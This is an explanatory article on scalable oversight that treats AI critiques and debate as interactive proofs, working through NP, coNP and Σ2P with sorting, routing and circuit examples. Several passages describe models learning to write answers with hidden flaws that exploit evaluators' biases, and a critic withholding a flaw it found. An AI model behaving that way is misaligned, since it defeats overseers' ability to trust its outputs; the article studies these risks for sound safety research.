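# AI critiques as checkable certificates: what interactive proofs say about AI critics and human judges

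## Background: AI critics, human judges and proof systems

An AI critic is a language model that reads another model's answer and writes a critique, a specific claim that the answer has a flaw. A judge, usually a human, then decides whether the critique is correct. Researchers consider this a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks whose results they cannot easily assess on their own. Some have compared the critic and judge setup to the proof systems of computational complexity theory, in which a weak party checks an argument from a strong party it has no reason to trust.

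Developers train language models by having a person score outputs and then making high-scoring outputs more likely. This works only if the person can tell a good output from a bad one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if the person does not check carefully, the model may learn to write answers that look good but contain systematic flaws that exploit the person's biases. Carefully checking a long program or many factual claims takes effort and expertise that the person may not have.

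Saunders and colleagues give the example of a short passage about a quiet king who gives no orders and does all the work himself. The task is to summarise the story's setting, and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique, a single sentence, is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The passage ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the judge can check this in seconds. To assess the summary without help, the judge would have to compare every part of it with the passage and also notice what it leaves out. They base their approach on this difference in effort, and give a second example from programming, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

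The saving grows with the length of the answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) discuss a model that drafts a legal contract, an example they credit to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The contract is good only if every passage is good, and only a human can judge whether it is. Paying a lawyer to read the whole contract for one training label would cost far too much, but a check of one suspicious clause might be affordable.

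A judge who correctly accepts a critique knows that the answer has a flaw. It is less clear what the judge knows after rejecting a critique or receiving none. Complexity theory has precise terms for this difference.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theorists classify yes/no questions by how fast the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that it stops within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. The class P contains the yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. For example, P contains the question of whether two whole numbers share a divisor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm answers it by repeated division with remainder, using at most about five divisions for each decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational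 Complexity Theory*.

Trial division, by contrast, looks for a divisor of a number by trying every smaller number in turn. Each extra binary digit doubles the work. A number with only 60 binary digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds, so the method soon becomes impractical. Theorists therefore use polynomial time to stand for "feasible". The match is loose, since an algorithm of n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but, as Cook (2022) remarks in *The P versus NP Problem*, no computer could finish it even for n = 10.

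For many questions nobody knows a fast way to find the answer, but there is a fast way to check a "yes" once somebody supplies the right evidence. NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of these questions. Write L for the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes". Then L is in NP if there are a fixed number k and a polynomial-time checking procedure R such that, for every input w,

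w ∈ L if and only if there is a string y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ and R(w, y) holds.

The bars stand for length, and y is the certificate. The definition requires y to be short and R to be fast, but it doesn't limit the work of finding y.

In Sudoku, for example, the input w is the puzzle, and the question is whether it has a solution. Theorists let the grid grow, because the input length of a 9-by-9 puzzle is fixed. The certificate is a filled-in grid. R checks that the grid keeps the printed numbers and repeats no number in any row, column or box. This check takes one pass, although finding the grid may take a long search.

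The reverse question is whether the puzzle is unsolvable. A filled-in grid proves that the answer is "no". Questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates make up the class coNP. Proving a "yes" means convincing someone that no solution exists. A record of every failed attempt would do this, but its length grows extremely fast with the size of the grid, and nobody has found a short certificate that works for every unsolvable puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes and that P is smaller than NP, but neither belief has been proved.

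Some questions do have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. Cook gives this example: does the number b have a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a? Take b = 8051 and a = 90. The answer is "yes", and the certificate is 83, which a single division confirms. With a = 80 the answer is "no", and the certificate is the complete prime factorisation, 8051 = 83 × 97. The checker tests that both factors are prime (a polynomial-time test exists), multiplies them, and confirms that neither is below 80. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, 8051 has no other prime factors, and so no divisor between 1 and 80. All of these checks stay fast for numbers of several hundred digits, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the factors on an ordinary computer.

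The question for an AI critic is "does this answer have a flaw?", and a critique is a candidate certificate for "yes". If every flaw has a short critique that the judge can check, this question looks like a member of NP, and its complement, "is this answer free of flaws?", looks like a member of coNP. A critique that fails the check doesn't show that the answer is free of flaws, just as a wrongly filled-in Sudoku grid doesn't show that the puzzle is unsolvable.

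### Provers and verifiers

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described NP as an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power writes down a string and a verifier checks it in polynomial time. Two of the requirements they set for such a procedure are now called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover can make any true claim pass the verifier's check. Soundness means that a false claim fails the check whatever the prover says, except perhaps with small probability. The Sudoku check is complete because every solvable puzzle has a grid that passes, and sound because no grid passes for an unsolvable puzzle.

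They then generalised this form of NP. In an interactive proof system, the verifier may toss coins and exchange several messages with the prover, with a small chance of error. For a true claim of length n, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ when it deals with the honest prover. For a false claim, it may accept with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whatever machine takes the prover's place. For each k, both conditions must hold once n is large enough. Repeating the exchange and taking a majority vote reduces the error much further.

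Completeness concerns a prover that follows the protocol, while soundness covers every possible prover, including one built to deceive, so the verifier needs to trust only its own coin flips. This makes interactive proofs attractive for AI safety. Chen and colleagues treat the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier, and observe that a powerful but untrusted prover facing a weak verifier closely resembles a model being trained and supervised by its developers.

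Goldwasser and colleagues also note that their definition is one-sided. The prover must be able to convince the verifier that a true claim is true, but need not be able to convince it that a false claim is false. A proof system for the claim "this answer has a flaw" therefore need not provide a way to prove that an answer has no flaws.

László Babai arrived at a similar system independently, and both versions appeared in 1985. Babai and Moran (1988) tell it as a story about King Arthur, who knows that the wizard Merlin has supernatural intellectual powers but does not trust him. If the matter in dispute belongs to NP, Merlin hands over a witness (another word for a certificate) and Arthur checks it. For harder matters Arthur tosses coins and Merlin must respond to them. In Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*|

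In a later retelling, Merlin is "infinitely intelligent but never trusted" and Arthur is reasonable but impatient. The main formal difference between the two systems is that Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, whereas the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues may keep its tosses secret. Goldwasser and Sipser soon proved that both systems can establish the same claims.

In AI oversight, the critic acts as the prover and the judge as the verifier. Completeness means that whenever an answer has a flaw, the critic can produce a critique that the judge accepts. Soundness means that when an answer has no flaw, the judge rejects every critique of it, however persuasive.

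### Human judgement as an oracle

A verifier in complexity theory runs a program that somebody could write down, but nobody can do this for a human judgement such as a lawyer's decision that a clause is unfair. Theorists handle this with an oracle, a black box that answers questions and whose inner workings no party can inspect. Cook traces the idea to Turing's work on computability, where a machine can query an oracle that answers correctly. Chen and colleagues use an oracle to represent human judgement or an outside source such as the web.

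Suppose the contract has 200 clauses and that its quality depends on each clause separately. A human-judgement oracle takes one clause and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To approve the contract without help, a program must consult the oracle 200 times. If clause 137 is unacceptable and a critic names it, the program can confirm the flaw with one consultation, so the number 137 works as a certificate that the contract is flawed. No comparable certificate exists for a contract without flaws, because if the oracle is a true black box, the last clause could still be unacceptable after 199 favourable answers.

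A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. Other theorems, including some of the most famous ones about interactive proofs, rely on the internal steps of a computation and can fail when part of it is a black box. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

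An oracle's verdicts count as correct by definition. If the lawyer is tired and approves an unfair clause, the proof treats that clause as fair. Modelling human judgement as an oracle lets theorists reason about it without a theory of how it works, but it leaves out human error.

### From proof systems to AI oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied these ideas to the supervision of AI. It likens P to the tasks a person can demonstrate, and NP to the tasks a person cannot perform but can judge. For example, few people could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A model could be trained to point out such flaws, but its claim about a flaw may itself be subtly wrong, and so may the reply to that claim.

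They proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements before a judge who picks the winner. To compare debate with complexity classes, they replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and gave the models unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, a judge who checks a single witness can settle questions in NP, and longer debates can settle questions in classes that theorists believe to be larger. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the mathematics to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997 on arguments between competing, computationally unlimited provers, and calls the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong for AI.

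In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues applied the comparison to critiques. The next level above NP is part of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes defined by alternating "there is" and "for all" in front of an efficient check. The standard hard problem at that level is, in effect, to decide whether there is an answer to which no recognisable critique exists. Saunders and colleagues argue that critiques are a particularly natural form of assistance because the human in such a problem only has to recognise a valid critique when one appears.

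Two claims have come out of this work. The first is that a single checked critique is like an NP certificate, because it replaces a hard question about a whole answer with an easy question about one point. The second is that the same limited judge can settle questions higher up the polynomial hierarchy if there are further rounds in which models criticise critiques and then defend them.

Irving and colleagues cautioned that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and they did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem that debate can solve in theory. They hoped that the strength of the models and the ability to train them, rather than the weakness of the human judge, might limit what people can supervise. That hope depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they left it to experiments to determine in which settings this is true.

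## Writing a critique protocol as a formula

One can find out what a critique protocol could establish in principle by writing it as a logical formula and looking up the complexity class for formulas of that shape. Irving and colleagues did this for debate, and the same steps work for a single critique. The first step is to list the speakers in order, the verdict training rewards each one for, and what the judge finally checks. A speaker rewarded when the judge says "yes" becomes "there is" (∃), and a speaker rewarded when the judge says "no" becomes "for all" (∀). The judge's check goes at the end of the formula.

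The rule assumes that everyone plays perfectly. One statement that produces a "yes" is enough for a speaker who needs that verdict, because a perfect speaker will find it. When the speaker needs a "no", the verdict is "yes" only if every possible statement leads to "yes". The whole formula is therefore true exactly when the judge says "yes" under perfect play.

Suppose the question q asks for a program that sorts every list of up to n whole numbers within a stated number of steps. The answer a is a program that supposedly does this, and a critique c is a list that the program gets wrong. For example, if the program drops repeated entries, it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the original list is a critique. The judge runs the program on that list, looks for neighbouring entries in the wrong order, and checks that no entry is missing or extra. Saunders and colleagues used almost the same check in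 an artificial task where models alphabetized words. A critique there had to name a missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order, such as "evolve" before "estimate".

Both limits in q are necessary. Without the limit on steps, the judge might wait forever for a program that never stops. The limit on length is needed because NP allows only short certificates, and the shortest list that exposes a fault might be vastly longer than the program. Both limits may grow at most polynomially with the length of the question and the program.

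### One critique of a given answer

Write V(q, a, c) = 1 if the judge accepts critique c of answer a to question q, and V(q, a, c) = 0 if the judge rejects it. Only the critic speaks, and training rewards it when the judge accepts. The protocol becomes

a has a flaw if and only if ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1,

where c ranges over strings of polynomial length. V runs in polynomial time, so this is an NP statement. The input is the pair (q, a), the certificate is c, and V is the checking procedure.

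The claim that a is free of flaws is the negation. If there is no critique that V accepts, then V rejects every critique:

a is free of flaws if and only if ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0.

This is a coNP statement, and in the example it means that the program sorts every permitted list. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orderings, which a computer can try one by one. Twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and testing them all at a million lists per second would take about 77,000 years. For many sorting programs, a mathematician can avoid the test by proving from the code that the program works. If NP and coNP differ, then for some coNP questions, not every true case has a short proof.

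Saunders and colleagues trained their models on three tasks that correspond to the parts of this formula. In the "critiqueability" task, the model judges whether an answer contains flaws, that is, whether the ∃ statement is true. In the "critique" task, it writes the string c. In the "helpfulness" task, it judges whether a given critique is valid and helpful, that is, it evaluates V. The protocol relies on a person who can do the helpfulness task but may be unable to do the other two.

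### What an accepted critique proves and what silence leaves open

The formula treats "a has a flaw" and "V accepts some critique of a" as the same thing. For a real judge and a real critic, the link between flaws and verdicts depends on three separate conditions:

- Soundness: if V accepts a critique of a, then a really has a flaw.
- Short evidence: if a has a flaw, then V accepts some short critique of it.
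- Successful search: if V accepts some short critique of a, then the critic produces one.

The judge needs only soundness to trust an accepted critique. If the judge runs the program on the list 3, 1, 3 and gets 1, 3, the program is faulty, no matter who suggested the list or why.

When the critic produces no acceptable critique, the judge can conclude that the answer has no flaw only if both of the other conditions hold. Successful search implies that no acceptable critique exists, and short evidence then implies that the answer has no flaw. Together, these two conditions make up completeness.

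Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this asymmetry to rank language models on mathematics too hard for people to grade. The models pose questions to one another and critique one another's answers, and a judge rules only on the specific error alleged. They call a subject "witness-admitting" if wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can verify from a local excerpt. They also require that the judge never uphold an invalid witness, so a verified witness shows that the answer is wrong. If nobody produces one, they conclude only that the answer "survived scrutiny, not that it is correct". They call such an answer critique-resilient relative to a particular set of critics, judge and budget, so a stronger critic may still show that it is wrong.

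A judge learns hardly more from a rejected critique than from silence. If the critic names the list 5, 2, 9 and the program sorts it correctly, the judge learns only that the program works on that list. In practice, a critic with no valid critique often writes one that gets rejected instead of staying silent, because a developer can make a critic always write something. Saunders and colleagues had their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique or trust one. In their training data, they recorded an answer as free of flaws exactly when the labeller wrote no critique of it, although this shows only that one labeller found nothing to write down.

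The search can also fail because the critic withholds what it found. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful, which in effect puts a powerful model on the judge's side. Anyone who reads a critic's silence as approval likewise assumes that the critic is truthful. If a critic knows that the list 3, 1, 3 breaks the program but doesn't say so, the judge is no better off than with a critic that never found the list.

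### Why the same critique appears at two levels

A single critique is an NP certificate, while Irving and colleagues place a game with one answer and one reply one level higher, at Σ2P. These classifications are consistent because the two classes apply to different questions.

In the NP statement somebody has already supplied the program. In the two-step game the players receive only q. One model must come up with a program, and training rewards it if the program survives. A critic then looks for a list that breaks the program, and training rewards the critic if it succeeds. The translation rule gives

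∃a ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0,

or "there is an answer to which no acceptable critique exists". Irving and colleagues write the same thing as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where H returns 1 if the answer stands. Questions of this form make up Σ2P.

| The players receive | Question in the example | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| q and a | Does this program fail on some list? | ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1 | NP |
| q and a | Does this program sort every list? | ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0 | coNP |
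| q only | Is there a program that sorts every list? | ∃a ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0 | Σ2P |

The formula for the game puts "there is an answer" in front of the coNP statement. So a good program does not work as an NP certificate here, because the judge would still have to confirm that it sorts every list.

The game question is easy for sorting because textbooks contain many sorting programs. It gets harder if q also limits the program to, say, thirty instructions, because we may not know whether such a short program exists. Membership in Σ2P only sets an upper limit on difficulty, so an individual question can be much easier than the hardest ones in the class.

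The NP reading describes what the judge can confirm, while the Σ2P reading describes what ideal training would produce. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online post that catalogues oversight proposals by class, counts a proposal as reaching a class if the trained model's answers are correct when training reaches its optimum. The post notes that this does not mean a person could verify those answers. After one round of the sorting game, the judge has seen one program and one list, and can confirm at most that the program fails on that list. Concluding that the program sorts every list requires assuming that the players are perfectly trained.

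### Five training methods and their levels

Saunders and colleagues use this scheme to classify five ways of training a model, according to the feedback each requires from people. Level 0 is P, level 1 covers NP and coNP, and level 2 covers Σ2P and Π2P, which puts "for all" first. The table below applies their classification to the sorting program.

| Training method | What the human does | What training rewards | Level |
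|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Writes sorting programs | Imitating the human | 0 |
| Learning from human evaluations | Reads the model's program and looks for flaws | Programs in which the human finds no flaw | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Checks the one list that the critic names | Programs with no critique that the human judges valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Checks critiques, and also evaluates programs with the critic's help | Programs in which the assisted human finds no flaw | 2 |
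| Iterative refinement | Edits the model's program | Programs that the human cannot improve | 0 |

In behavioural cloning the model copies human demonstrations, so a person must solve the problem before the model can learn the solution. Nobody presents arguments, and the formula is just H(q), a polynomial-time procedure H applied to the question q.

In learning from human evaluations, the model proposes a program and a person evaluates it, which gives ∃a H(q, a). The person no longer has to write the program but does have to judge all of it. H must run in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time test that can tell, for every program, whether it sorts every list. H can therefore represent only the person's conclusion after reading the code. Training then favours programs in which the person finds no flaw, and these could well include one that silently drops repeated entries.

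Two-step debate is the two-step game. Saunders and colleagues describe a simple version in which one model writes an answer, a model writes a critique, and the human counts the answer as good if and only if the critique is not helpful. The critic does all the searching through possible lists, so the human only has to evaluate V, not the whole program.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people train a helper on a narrower task and then use it to help them evaluate the next agent. Saunders and colleagues place this method at level 2 by using another definition of Σ2P, as the class of questions that become NP questions when the checker can consult an oracle for NP. The human is the checker, and a critic trained on human evaluations acts as the oracle by answering whether some list breaks the program. Unlike in two-step debate,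 the human still evaluates the program, and can weigh several critiques or ignore them all.

The 2018 paper writes this arrangement as ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where x is the agent's behaviour, y is the helper's assistance and φ is the human's evaluation. Much of the assistance it describes does not fit the formula. In one example, the helper summarises a novel's plot and checks the spelling so that a person can judge the book more quickly. The helper is not rewarded for getting the novel rejected, so there is no reason to represent it with "for all". "For all" is appropriate when the helper's job is to find the worst weakness. Saunders and colleagues accordingly call the assistance needed to move up the hierarchy "inherently critique-like".

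Iterative refinement is at level 0 because the human supplies answers directly by editing the model's, and Saunders and colleagues say it is not apparent whether this can solve any problem outside P. They add that the method may be very powerful while the model's computation is the bottleneck, but the comparison with proof systems suggests that it will become less useful as models grow stronger. A person who spots the missing 3 can repair the program only if it is simple enough for them to rewrite.

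These levels depend on how the human behaves as well as on which method is used. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that recursive reward modelling, with further recursion, reaches a larger class than the 2018 paper claimed. In the proof, the human scores outputs by their distance from a computed target instead of judging whether they look good. The post describes all its results as lower bounds, since a cleverer strategy for the human might reach a larger class.

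### Which steps are assumptions

Part of this translation holds by definition. If V is a polynomial-time procedure and c is a short string, then ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1 is an NP statement and ∃a ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0 is a Σ2P statement. The translation relies on assumptions when V stands for a person and the quantifiers stand for trained models.

**An unbounded critic.** The formula ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1 is true whenever an acceptable critique exists, even if no feasible search would find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy may exist even if nobody can find it. They doubt that any AI will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), because physics probably does not allow a machine that much faster than ordinary or quantum computers. They suggest that an AI that seems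 to solve such problems has learned something about the instances that occur in practice. Their debaters must also learn the judge's standard from the verdicts. They prove that in some cases two opposed debaters can never learn it, while two cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes.

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* draws the harsher conclusion that, if no physical machine can play these games perfectly, safety arguments about perfect play do not establish the safety of any machine that developers train. Another replies that results about the optimum are still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data gives some reason to trust it. The first objection counts heavily against the Σ2P reading, which is entirely about perfect play. It does not affect accepted critiques, because V can confirm a failing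 list however the critic found it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Both competing models there run in polynomial time, so the protocol cannot rely on a critic that can search through every possible list.

The levels might also differ less than they appear to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* supports its premise that evaluating is easier than producing by citing the common belief that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find failing lists as well as check them, and every level of the hierarchy would collapse into P. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes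 exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it would not settle whether P equals NP. A proof-checking program had verified the argument, but specialists, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, had not finished examining it.

**The formula assumes that V's single verdict on each critique is correct.** This is nearly true for the sorting program, since a computer can do the checking. With a human judge it is a strong assumption, and every wrongly accepted critique breaks soundness. Polynomial time also describes human abilities poorly, because a person has a fixed amount of time and attention whatever the class of the problem. According to another remark under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a person can solve a tiny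 instance of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

People also run out of time before they reach a verdict. Marro and colleagues therefore let the judge uphold a critique, reject it or leave it unresolved, and they discard unresolved cases. V has only two values, so running out of time must count as either rejecting or accepting the critique. If it counts as rejecting, a critique showing that a program runs forever on 3, 1, 3 fails. If it counts as accepting, a slow but correct program is judged flawed. The step limit in q removes the problem by making slowness a flaw. Similarly, for written answers, Marro and colleagues let a critic object that missing steps make an answer impossible to check within the budget.

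**A yes-or-no notion of flaw.** *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adopts a binary evaluation "for simplicity", but the flaws that real critiques identify differ in severity. Saunders and colleagues had labellers grade each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. In one of their samples, a labeller marked as helpful a critique that only changed "principals" to "principles". On a yes-or-no scale, that spelling mistake makes a summary flawed, just as a false statement would. The problem is worse in the two-step game, because if a critic can find a quibble the judge will accept in every answer, every answer loses and training does not favour good ones. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their own model for scoring critiques favoured nit-picking over severe flaws.

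Grades can go into the formula. Let S(q, a, c) be the severity of the flaw that critique c demonstrates, or 0 if it demonstrates none. The critic now looks for the c that makes S largest, and the answerer looks for the answer whose worst flaw is mildest:

min over a of max over c of S(q, a, c).

For any threshold s, we can ask whether some answer has no flaw of severity s or more, which is written ∃a ∀c S(q, a, c) < s. This is again a Σ2P statement, provided the judge can compute S in polynomial time. The judge now has to grade flaws consistently as well as recognise them, and somebody has to choose s. For the sorting program, s could be set so that a lost entry counts as a failure and a clumsy variable name does not.

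## Which flaws a single critique can expose

A critique can expose a flaw only if short evidence of that flaw exists, which depends largely on the logical form of the claim. A critic who attacks a claim argues for its negation, and negation swaps "for all" and "there is". If the negation starts with "there is" and the example can be checked efficiently, one example is enough to prove it, but this doesn't work if the negation starts with "for all".

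| Claim in the answer | What the critic must establish | Does one short critique suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Every item passes | Some item fails | Yes, if the judge can check an item |
| This option is the best | Some option is better | Yes, if the judge can compare two options |
| Some option passes | Every option fails | Not in general |
| At least k of N items pass | At least N − k + 1 items fail | Only if N − k is small |
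| Whatever happens, some response works | Some event defeats every response | Only if the judge can rule out every response |

### Claims that one example can refute

Naming one unfair clause refutes the claim that every clause in a contract is fair. Saunders and colleagues built artificial tasks in which one example also exposes the flaw. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and the critic names a wrong digit and its correct value. If the model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, the critic says that the first 5 should be a 4. In another, the model receives a solvable 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses that each join three conditions with "or". The model must assign values to the variables so that every clause is true. The critic names a clause that these values make false, and the judge looks up three values to confirm it.

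Omissions take more work to check. "This summary covers every important point" is false if one important point is missing, but the judge has to read the whole summary to confirm that it is missing. That is quick if the summary is a paragraph and slow if it is a 1,000-page report. When Saunders and colleagues collected critiques about missing information, they tried asking labellers to highlight the relevant text in the source passage, but a highlight only shows that the point is in the source. The judge could skip most of the reading if the answerer could reply with the page number where the point appears in the summary.

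"This is the best option" is also a "for all" claim, since it means that no other option is better. Suppose an answer gives a 412 km delivery route past 30 addresses as the shortest possible. A critic can refute this by listing a route of 405 km. The judge can check in minutes that the new route visits every address and that its distances add up to 405 km, even if the critic needed an enormous search to find it.

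The critique doesn't show that 405 km is the minimum, or that 412 km is a bad result. If the judge grades flaws by severity, the 7 km difference may count as minor. The judge also needs a way to compare options. A critic who disputes the claim "this is the best logo" can offer another logo, but the outcome depends on the judge's taste.

### Claims that one example cannot refute

Now suppose the answer is that a route of at most 400 km exists, with no route given. If the shortest route is 405 km, the claim is false, but to prove this the critic has to show that every route is longer than 400 km. Thirty addresses can be visited in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders.

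Some false claims of this form do have short refutations. If one address is 250 km from the depot by the shortest road, the round trip to it alone exceeds 400 km. The prime factorisation of 8051 refutes the claim that 8051 has a divisor between 1 and 80. Theorists doubt that every false "there is" claim has a short refutation, because NP would then equal coNP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time procedure can turn any NP question into a formula that is solvable exactly when the answer is "yes". If every unsolvable formula had a short refutation that a judge could check in polynomial time, a critic could refute any false NP claim by translating it into a formula and refuting the formula. Every NP question would then have short certificates for "no" as well as for "yes", which is what it means for NP to equal coNP.

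If the two classes differ, even a critic with unlimited computing power cannot refute every false "there is" claim with a short critique. The critic may compute that a claim is false but have no short proof that the judge can check.

The 3-SAT task of Saunders and colleagues avoids this problem because the answer must include values for the variables. If the model only had to answer whether a formula was solvable, and wrongly answered "yes", the critic would have no false clause to point to. In other tasks, developers can often require the answerer to provide an example of what it claims exists. If it claims that there is a route of at most 400 km, for instance, it must give the route. The critic can then dispute the route's length, and the judge can check it by adding up the distances.

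False counts are difficult for another reason, which is that no single item contradicts them. Suppose an answer says that at least 400 of 1,000 customer comments are complaints, when the true number is 300. The critic has to show 601 comments that aren't complaints, because only then do fewer than 400 remain. Similarly, if the answer gives average satisfaction as 7.2 out of 10 and the truth is 6.9, one customer's score is compatible with either figure. Over several rounds, a critic can narrow a false count down to one item by repeatedly splitting the comments in half. A judge can also estimate the share of complaints directly by checking comments at random.

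A claim that a plan works whatever happens has two quantifiers. Let e be an event, r a response, and W(e, r) = 1 if the judge finds that r deals with e. The claim and its negation are

claim: ∀e ∃r W(e, r) = 1
negation: ∃e ∀r W(e, r) = 0.

The negation is a Σ2P statement, one level above what a single critique can certify. Suppose a critic of an evacuation plan points out that a flood could close the bridge. The flood is the event e, but the planners may have a good response r, such as a ferry. A judge who upholds the critique without hearing the planners' reply may reject a sound plan.

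A single critique can expose a flaw in a plan if the plan already states how it would respond to events. For example, a critic can object to "If the bridge closes, use the ferry" by pointing out that a flood that closes the bridge would also stop the ferry. But a plan that states a response to every course of events can be very long, because twenty successive events that may or may not happen give more than a million combinations.

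### How many items the judge must see

Certificate complexity measures how much evidence a judge needs. Suppose an answer consists of N items, each either true or false, and the judge can learn whether an item is true only by examining it. A certificate is a set of items that settles the question whether the remaining items are true or false. The certificate complexity of a case is the size of its smallest certificate. For the whole question, theorists take the largest value over all cases, often separately for "yes" and "no" cases.

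A judge is asked whether a 1,000-line report contains a false line. If line 613 is false, checking that line is enough to prove the answer is yes, so the certificate complexity is 1. If every line is true, the judge must check all 1,000, because after 999 true lines the last could still be false.

Neither answer to the question "are most of these 1,001 items true?" has a short proof. To prove "yes", a critic must show the judge 501 true items, which are a majority even if the other 500 are false. Five hundred are not enough, because the 501 unseen items could all be false. By the same argument, a critic must show 501 false items to prove "no". A better critic doesn't help, since even one who knows every item must show the judge 501 of them.

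Certificate complexity measures only how much the judge must examine. The critic may have to read all 1,000 lines to find the flaw on line 613, and a weak critic may miss it.

### What the answerer has to write down

In the majority example, the judge needs 501 items because the answerer gave only a verdict. That number changes if the answerer must also mark each item as true or false.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research claim that counts as justified if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the answerer, Alice, marks 50 as supporting the claim. If there is no true majority, at least one of those 50 marks is wrong. Correcting it lowers the count to 49, so the critic, Bob, can overturn the result by pointing to one wrongly marked paper, though he may have to check all 50 to find it.

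If Alice instead marks 66 papers, a wrong result means that at least 17 of the marks are wrong, so checking one at random finds an error about one time in four. Bob's search becomes much easier, but the error he finds is less decisive, because correcting it still leaves 65 supporting papers. For his critique to win, the rules must make Alice lose for any wrong mark. An answerer with a correct result and one careless mark would then lose too.

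Li and colleagues also let Bob win by showing that Alice's result is too sensitive to small errors in her supporting claims. Under this rule, she could lose with a majority of 50 papers out of 99 even if every mark were right, so she needs an argument with a wider margin. They think this is reasonable when each supporting claim depends on fuzzy human judgement, since a few misjudged papers could reverse such a narrow majority.

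A critic has more to attack when the answerer writes more down. Saunders and colleagues remark that critiques are most interesting for answers that resemble explanations, such as a mathematical proof rather than a bare statement. For example, in 555,555 + 444,445, every column passes a carry to the next, so to check the first digit of the result, a judge must work through all six columns. If the answer also records the carries, the judge can check any column alone, using its two digits, the incoming carry, the digit written and the outgoing carry.

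A single critique can expose a wrong result in any calculation where each step uses only the question and earlier steps. If the final result is wrong, some step must be the first with a wrong value. Everything that step uses is correct, so the error must lie in the step itself, and a critic can point to it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this argument to calculate how little a judge needs to read. They consider a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of gates that each turn two bits into one, for example by AND or OR. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob claims that it outputs 1. The procedure has three steps:

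1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.

Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. He also wins if he names the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there, since that contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

For example, suppose a circuit has three gates and the input bits 1, 1, 0, 1. Gate 1 computes the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 computes the OR of the last two, and gate 3, the output gate, computes the AND of gates 1 and 2. All three gates should output 1. Alice falsely claims that the circuit outputs 0, and to defend this she writes 1 for gate 1, 0 for gate 2 and 0 for gate 3. Her value for gate 3 follows correctly from the other two, so checking only the output gate would not expose her. Bob points to gate 2, and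 the judge sees that 0 OR 1 is 1, not 0.

If the circuit outputs 0, Alice can write the correct values and Bob has no winning gate to name. If it outputs 1, she must write either 1 at the output gate or a wrong value somewhere, and Bob can win in both cases.

In a circuit with s gates, the gate's number takes log₂ s bits and its three values take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, the judge reads 23 bits. Bob uses 20 of them to identify the gate, and the other three are its values. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

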